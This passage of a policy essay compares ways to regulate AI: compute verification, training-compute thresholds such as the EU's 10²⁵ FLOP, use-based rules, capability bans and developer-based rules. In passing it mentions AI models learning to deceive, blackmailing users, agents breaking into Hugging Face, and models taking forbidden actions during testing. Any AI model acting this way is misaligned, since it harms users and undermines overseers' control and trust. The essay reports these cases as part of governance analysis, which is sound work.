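| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records, which show chip types and hours | Deployable now |
| Measuring a site's power use | Deployable now for finding large clusters, but not yet for identifying AI training |
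| Software that recognises AI training from its pattern of activity | Deployable now if customers cooperate |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| A meter inside the chip that counts operations | Needs research and development |

Recognition software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests, but it could still raise many false alarms where most jobs are something else. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 training jobs and 45 others, so about a third of its alarms would be false. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. It would presumably also struggle to tell a recommender system from a chatbot, which the November rule requires.

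Inspectors could learn more from a meter inside the chip. In one design, thousands of small security blocks each hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or only half a percent. But the blocks are spread across the chip, which leaves them physically exposed. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure. That is easier to protect, but the whole design depends on one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

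Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations. Engineers built them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can tamper with them. A regulator could perhaps adapt them for companies that want to comply, but they would be a poor safeguard against a hostile government.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering, and that deploying it widely enough would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, a treaty could first rely on it between mid-2032 and early 2035. The functions most important to a treaty are the least mature, and chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by the time they are ready. Ansari recommends aiming for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, because tamper-proof chips are probably not achievable. International nuclear inspectors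 work to a similar standard.

### Lawful uses, privacy and power

Advocates of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium. A chip specialist who was a leading adviser to the US government on export controls rejects the comparison. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can keep it out of bombs without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to monitor the people who use them.

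*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander's defence of Plan A on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares regulating chips to regulating controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, yet Xanax costs about $14 a month and nobody considers the system a dictatorship. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls about 30 percent a year, so a 5 percent increase would offset about seven weeks of that decline.

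Alexander also argues that ordinary users would barely notice such rules. An H100 costs around $40,000, so no phone or laptop that costs less contains one, and training a single frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the consumer devices in the world. But AI chips and consumer chips are not completely distinct. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, US rules from October 2023 required companies to notify the government about a small number of high-end gaming chips.

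The comparison with Xanax works less well on privacy. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the system monitors patients. Alexander points out that banks already monitor customers, and that the Trump administration imposed customer checks and laboratory tests on chips in January 2026 with little protest. But the chip rules apply only to sellers who want case-by-case review of exports to China or Macau, so they are a weak precedent for inspecting every large data centre.

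Companies have their own secrets to protect. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) suggest that software on a chip should record only limited information, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a training run has passed a size limit, and never the training data. Even a snapshot of the weights would be very valuable to a competitor or a spy. Bernabei and her colleagues expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted access to a suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could rule, so it remains unclear whether the government can force a company to help in this way.

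Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and developing inspection methods that protect privacy. The chip specialist spent months looking for a method that would detect only excessively risky computing and preserve the privacy of nearly all other users, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Ansari's survey gives a somewhat more hopeful view of verification, but nobody has yet built the methods that would reveal least about a customer's work. For now, a regulator who wants to know what a data centre is computing has to accept some loss of privacy.

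The two sides differ most about power. The specialist fears that whoever ran a strict worldwide system would control an essential resource and could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. The specialist thinks this is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, and that the system could well do more harm than the AI it was meant to prevent. Alexander replies that power will concentrate anyway if nobody intervenes, because one company may win the race to build superintelligence and its government may then take it over. Plan A would aim for 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries with roughly equal AI. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but make companies publish their algorithms so that others could build comparable models.

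Alexander admits that a government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. Two recent American measures give some support to that worry. The June directive let one official shut down a company's products by letter. The November rule makes foreign cloud companies in five countries apply for licences that their American competitors there don't need.

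The specialist accepts some export controls and customer checks, so the disagreement is mainly about what else a government should add. A later government could fairly easily abolish a register of who has the chips, but a switch that can halt any data centre gives its holder far more power. A government that misused the switch would have strong reasons to keep it.

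## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, meaning the total arithmetic in a training run, above which the developer has legal duties. Regulators use this single measure to pick out models. The threshold does not limit who may own chips or which algorithms developers may use, though it looks like a hardware rule because chips do the computing.

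The most important threshold in force is the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer uses more than that to train a general-purpose model, officials presume that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, had a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a lower one of 10²³ for models based on DNA or RNA, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*.

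### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a language model from two choices it makes before training begins:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model sees in training. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

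For a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of compute is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of the American one. The developer would have duties in the EU but would not have had to report the model under Biden's order.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and a second method based on hardware, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would finish the run above in about 56 days.

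The formula applies to dense models, which use every weight for every token. Developers can also build sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If the model above used 20 billion of its 200 billion weights for each token, training it would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, even though its file would be just as large.

### What the total includes

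Two honest developers could report different totals for the same model, because they may disagree about where training starts and ends. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, note that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The AI Act uses a cumulative total, and the Commission's guidelines explain what belongs in it:

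| Computing | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning before release | Yes |
| Generating private training data with an AI model, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| The earlier training of any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
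| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training another model whose outputs teach the new one | No |

Excluding safety tests from the count makes sense, because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to run fewer of them. Excluding research is more questionable, because a developer can use a lot of compute to find a more efficient method without any of it counting, and the final run then needs less compute.

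The research exemption covers computing that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It may also become hard to apply if an AI system runs the experiments and then writes the new training code itself.

The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer could acceptably report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after using as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Unlike the US export formula for chips, the guidelines also count all operations equally, regardless of how many bits each number has. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can finish sooner on the same chips, but its total for the AI Act does not change.

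### Why regulators chose compute

Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute is one of the best available ways to identify models that may be dangerous. A developer can estimate compute before training, so duties can begin before the model exists. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares small companies and university researchers.

The argument for these rules depends on a link between compute and ability. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

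Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for near misses. Pistillo and colleagues reply that this distinction is often the one that matters, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. If they are correct, regulators have good reason to examine every very large model, because its developer may not know what it can do. But regulators cannot expect to set a threshold exactly where a dangerous ability begins.

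The Commission's lower threshold shows how approximate these numbers are. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does just one thing. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier draft proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after considering who trains models of each size, without measuring how dangerous the models are. It decided that the smaller models in its sample came from academics and non-profits and did not represent those the Act should cover.

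The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore ways to improve a model's results after training. These are strong objections to treating 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as a measure of danger. They are weaker against a threshold used only to choose which models officials should look at first, because it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

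### Thresholds in proposed treaties

International proposals differ even more widely than existing laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set thresholds: MIRI's draft treaty, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Monitoring or a licence above | Ban above |
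|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The 200-billion-weight model described earlier would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. MIRI wants to stop general-purpose AI from advancing, so its limit has to be below what today's leading developers use. The proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ allow larger models under supervision.

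MIRI would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Aguirre and Miotti et al. would limit computing speed as well as total compute. At Miotti et al.'s limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, which would give inspectors time to notice.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Training compute is expensive, so developers already have a reason to use less of it, and a legal threshold gives them another. Hyperdimensional contrasts their situation with that of American banks, which face stricter rules as they get larger. Banks generally want to grow, so they tend to grow into the stricter rules, whereas AI developers want to get the same results with less compute.

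The effect on a threshold follows from a simple formula. Suppose that a certain capability takes C₀ operations today, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by g every year. After t years, it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, these rates give very different results:

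| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | About 7 months |

If legislators set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because models of that size worry them, and algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they would have to lower it to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP within two years to keep covering models with the same abilities. If efficiency grew sixtyfold each year, they would have to lower it in that time to below 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the EU normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

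Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, partly because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell sixfold each year, the same chips could train one in 65 days after two years.

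At sixtyfold progress, even 16 H100s could do it in about six weeks. MIRI's treaty would not require monitoring of a group that small.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for two models to be equally capable. Researchers can compare how well models predict text, or how well they perform on tests of skills such as coding. Ho and colleagues combine many such tests into one scale so that they can compare models that never took the same test. The two measures can give different results because developers now do much of their work after pre-training. For example, they might find a better way to teach a model to solve science problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

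How much an algorithm improves efficiency also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design saves only 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers could therefore accurately report either almost no progress or a breakthrough, depending on the size of the model they tested.

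Outside researchers also lack data, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. If researchers believe a new model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it took 10²⁶, they will attribute gains from better methods to extra hardware and underestimate algorithmic progress by a factor of three.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also be changing. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Compute and data also affect the errors, so the figures do not isolate the rate of algorithmic progress. But they are a good reason not to set a threshold that assumes the old rate will continue.

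### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is the clearest evidence so far that a leading model can fall below a well-known compute threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes training after pre-training, and quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less". If Biden's order had still been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report most of these models under the order's general threshold.

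Kaplan's statement applied only to most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ might therefore still cover a developer's biggest model while missing others that are nearly as good.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on it had already left one serious case outside regulation, the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a Californian AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

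McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Whether or not it does, he identified a basic unfairness in compute thresholds. Suppose two developers build equally capable models, one with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other with 2 × 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ imposes duties only on the less efficient developer, although both models are equally dangerous.

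backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. Plan A, for instance, would make developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that only monitored data centres could make full use of them. The worry is reasonable, but 10²⁶ operations would still take 1,000 H100s more than six years. A smaller total would be more alarming: 10²⁵ would take them less than eight months. Since Kaplan did not say how much less than 10²⁶ each model used, nobody outside the company can tell how close that danger is.

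### Computing after training

A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power its user uses for each answer. Suppose that a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each try and that a program can check its answers. If the user lets it try 60 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The extra tries make the model far more useful without adding to its training compute. Models can also improve their answers by reasoning for longer before they reply.

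Ansari points out that the EU's presumption and Biden's order both ignored the computing a model uses to answer. In his hypothetical example, a developer might need 10²⁶ operations to train a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The trade-off will vary between tasks. Substituting reasoning for training works best where answers are easy to check, as with computer code, and less well where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one.

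Barnett offers a partial answer. If a model becomes dangerous only when someone uses a huge amount of computing to generate its answers, that person will need a large cluster, which inspectors may already be watching. This would help under a treaty that monitors data centres, but the AI Act's threshold depends on a figure that developers estimate themselves.

A separate threshold for the compute used to produce answers would be difficult to write. A developer knows the total training compute before it releases a model, but customers decide afterwards how long to let it work. Ansari reviews 20 ways to oversee models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology that companies already sell or run. None of the 20 is adequate against a powerful government that runs the model itself.

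### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also avoid a threshold by distilling a large model into a small one. Suppose the large model has a trillion weights, took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and produces a trillion tokens of private training data. Each token requires about two operations per weight, so generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the small model's own training takes another 5 × 10²⁴, its total under the Commission's guidelines is 7 × 10²⁴, and the presumption of systemic risk does not apply.

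If the developer had started from the large model's weights instead, it would have had to count the full 10²⁶, even though the new model could be just as capable either way. A practical reason for the difference is that a developer that buys answers from another company usually cannot find out how much compute that company used for training. But the exemption applies even when one company owns both models and knows the figure.

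### Changing the number or adding other tests

Supporters of thresholds accept many of these criticisms and first propose keeping the number up to date. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ figure, although Ansari notes that the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. It is harder to decide whether to raise or lower the number. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, while Anthropic wants to lower the threshold in American rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

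Many developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, whose abilities are least understood. But if legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they need to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

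Hyperdimensional argues that a compute threshold fails whether it rises over time or stays fixed. A rising threshold would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, and miss smaller developers that reach the same abilities soon afterwards. A fixed one would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight. The article proposes that regulation of models rely on existing law and technical standards instead of thresholds, but it would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

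Regulators can also combine compute with other criteria. The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer of a model above that threshold can contest the classification. Some American states combine compute with the developer's revenue.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that would reflect better algorithms directly. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports, Pachocki wants developers to compare models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

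perplexity = e^L

L is the average prediction error over the tokens in a test. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If a better algorithm raises the probability to one in two, the perplexity drops to 2, even if the developer used no extra compute. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better.

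Perplexity has its own weaknesses. Kaplan notes that it does not reflect what a model learns after pre-training, when developers teach it to write code and solve problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows that a developer could also manipulate perplexity. A model built never to use the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, and would like it to limit algorithmic progress as well. Otherwise, developers could store up better methods and make a sudden leap when the limit ended.

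Compute thresholds are easiest to defend when they only select models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using them to detect models that may be risky, then deciding on safety measures after examining those models. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify officials and test the model, and would face heavier duties only if the tests found a problem. Pistillo and colleagues also describe a threshold as a filter. This approach limits the harm from setting the threshold too low, because the developer of a harmless model has to do only some paperwork and testing. It helps much less if the threshold is too high, because officials may never examine a dangerous model that falls below it.

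Even a first filter therefore requires an estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs, which depends on the best algorithms available. To make that estimate and track how quickly the requirement is falling, regulators would need developers to report each major model's training compute and test results, since counting chips would not provide this information. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish some of it voluntarily, even though doing so reveals it to competitors. A legislature that wants to leave algorithms unregulated can still require such reports, and would otherwise have to guess where to set a compute threshold.

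## Rules on uses, capabilities or developers

A compute threshold depends on how a developer made a model. A legislator can instead regulate what people do with the model, what it can do, or the company that built it, without choosing between algorithms and hardware. Rules on uses match patent law most closely, because patent law protects an idea only in a specific application.

### The European Union's lists of uses

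The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI as well as models. Article 5 bans some uses. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry heavy duties. They include screening job applicants, grading exams, judging whether someone can repay a loan and assessing asylum claims. AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, also counts as high-risk. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer or bank that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it.

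The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products.

Suppose a company has one model that can analyse both text and video. If the marketing staff use it to write slogans, the company has almost no duties under the Act. If the personnel department uses it to rank job applications, the high-risk duties apply. If managers use it to detect frustration on employees' faces in video calls, they break the law. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. A European patent examiner likewise counts a neural network as a technical contribution when it is used in a heart monitor, but not when the same network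 sorts a law firm's documents.

### The case for regulating only uses

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues that legislators should rely on this approach. As AI-Radar summarises the argument, anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences and limits on open weights burden the companies that obey them while others get around them. Duties should instead increase with the risk of each use. The point about copying holds for published models, but security rules can still protect a model kept only on its developer's servers.

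Marc Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no separate rules for making hammers. It does have separate rules for making explosives, so the comparison works only for models that can do no more damage than a hammer.

Rules on uses can also cost more than rules on models, because AI has far more users than developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and larger business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill also covered small choices that lead up to a decision. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed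 an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Careful drafting could exclude some of these cases, but not necessarily this one, since the EU's high-risk list includes targeted job advertisements.

### Harms that come before any use

A list of risky uses, such as hiring or assessing loans, would miss a company that uses a model only to help write its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to use-based rules is about dangers like this. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and its users are unlikely to detect this later. Users may even be the victims, for instance if the model blackmails them, so it makes little sense to put the duty on them.

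In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht extends the objection to all rules that treat AI as an ordinary product. He thinks these rules miss models that a developer loses control of before release. He also thinks they fail to stop a developer that feels forced by a race to launch an unsafe model, because the developer may break the rules and accept the penalty.

Leicht also argues that judging each use separately hides trade-offs. The general knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal, and a regulator who looks only at crime has no reason to consider the model's value as a tutor. He criticises the EU AI Act for subjecting the same system to general, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. He would rather regulate the inputs to AI, which for him include control over data, compute and models, as well as the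 companies that build AI. He accepts that this would allow some preventable scams and job losses.

His argument is convincing for internal use, but less so for the slow social effects he also mentions. He suggests that the gradual spread of smartphones may have harmed teenagers' mental health, which no review of a single product would have caught. Rules on phone makers' research budgets would not have caught it either. Replacing product rules with input rules also doesn't solve the problem of the desperate developer, who can break either kind.

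### Banning a capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system qualifies if it outperforms people at most mental tasks or in most fields, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

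*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, worded the first definition differently. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals skilled people at most tasks without surpassing them would therefore fall under the summary's definition but not the bill's.

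The bill would also ban systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

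Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' press release supports that reading, since it says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but a ban on any system with one listed trait could cover most leading models.

The trait of deceiving humans is especially broad. A model that can bluff at poker or write a convincing con artist for a novel has the capacity to deceive. If the bill is meant to cover only models that deceive their users on their own initiative, it needs to specify that, and officials then need a way to tell a lie from a mistake. The word "greatly" is also unclear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period,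 mostly because of AI's help with research. The bill does not specify whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly".

Even a clear trait can be hard to find. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, and testers try 500 times. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent. After release, the same model would take the action about 1,000 times in a million attempts. The testers also have to try the right situations. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls it practically impossible to anticipate every task, tool and context in which someone might use a model, since some of the tools may not exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation after release, which would catch some failures but come too late for a catastrophic one.

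Penalties could discourage developers from testing for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to investigate or disclose it. Under this bill, building a system with such a property would be a crime. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports sentences of up to 20 years, and *Reason* notes that they would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A company that never tested whether its system could hack could more easily claim it did not know of the risk.

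### Outcomes and measurable precursors

Another problem with the bill's second definition of superintelligence is that nobody can safely test whether a system can destroy humanity. A lawyer who favours a ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) therefore argues that such a ban should not be defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent. A law has to work before the harm occurs, and inspectors can't measure an outcome until it happens. Nuclear agreements instead use concrete precursors, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Some of these figures guide inspections and exports without banning anything by themselves, but officials can check all of them.

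Samuel Morse's broadest telegraph claim failed under American patent law because it described a result without the means of achieving it. A ban on superintelligence also describes a result, but its drafters want the breadth that defeated Morse's claim, because they aim to cover every means of reaching superintelligence. The difficulty with such a ban is that a developer cannot tell in advance which methods lead to the forbidden result.

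The bill's list of precursors partly follows the lawyer's advice, but a trait such as deception has no standard unit of measurement. A legislator could define a measure by naming a set of tests and a threshold score. For example, a model might count as automating AI research if it completed half of 200 listed research tasks without help. Developers could then train a model to score 49 percent, so the tests would have to be secret and change often. An outside body would also have to run them, since a developer may prefer not to know the result. The law would still need another way to decide who must submit a model for testing.

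The bill already has one such trigger. According to Stan, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Cappelletti gave the bill poor odds in the Congress that ends in January 2027. Casar has since said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) should be a priority for the next Congress. Reason points out that the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

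### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these definitions by regulating companies, an approach they call entity-based regulation. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only compute spending.

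One argument for regulating developers compares AI to banking. A new drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each drug separately. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. AI developers likewise change their models constantly, and one weak point can affect everything they build. If a thief steals a valuable training method, or a disloyal employee sabotages the security system, a rule on the properties of models may not cover the failure.

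Regulating the company also helps when two models are more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful agent with no knowledge of how to make biological threats and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass a test on its own, but the developer could connect them.

Rules on developers also depend less on what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their systems, so a rule that requires a report on each new model must define which changes count. A covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report major decisions in between. This would reduce the problem, but officials would still have to define "major".

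A large developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier such a trick would be obvious. They are more worried about dangerous models from companies too small to qualify. If such models became common, strict rules on possession and use might follow. They think such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They favour strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

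### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a test of the model with a test of the company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

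All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send state officials summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. This last requirement partly answers the complaint that regulators see only what reaches the market.

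New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

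The Californian law requires a developer's framework to cover only its frontier models, so the law is less entity-based than it looks. A large company's more efficient models can fall outside the framework, and Kaplan's disclosure implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models do.

### A small firm with an efficient model

Suppose a firm with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is as capable as a frontier model that took 2 × 10²⁶. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the training takes about 11 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. The firm spends a total of $80 million a year on research and offers its model in Europe and the United States.

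| Rule | Does it reach the firm? |
|---|---|
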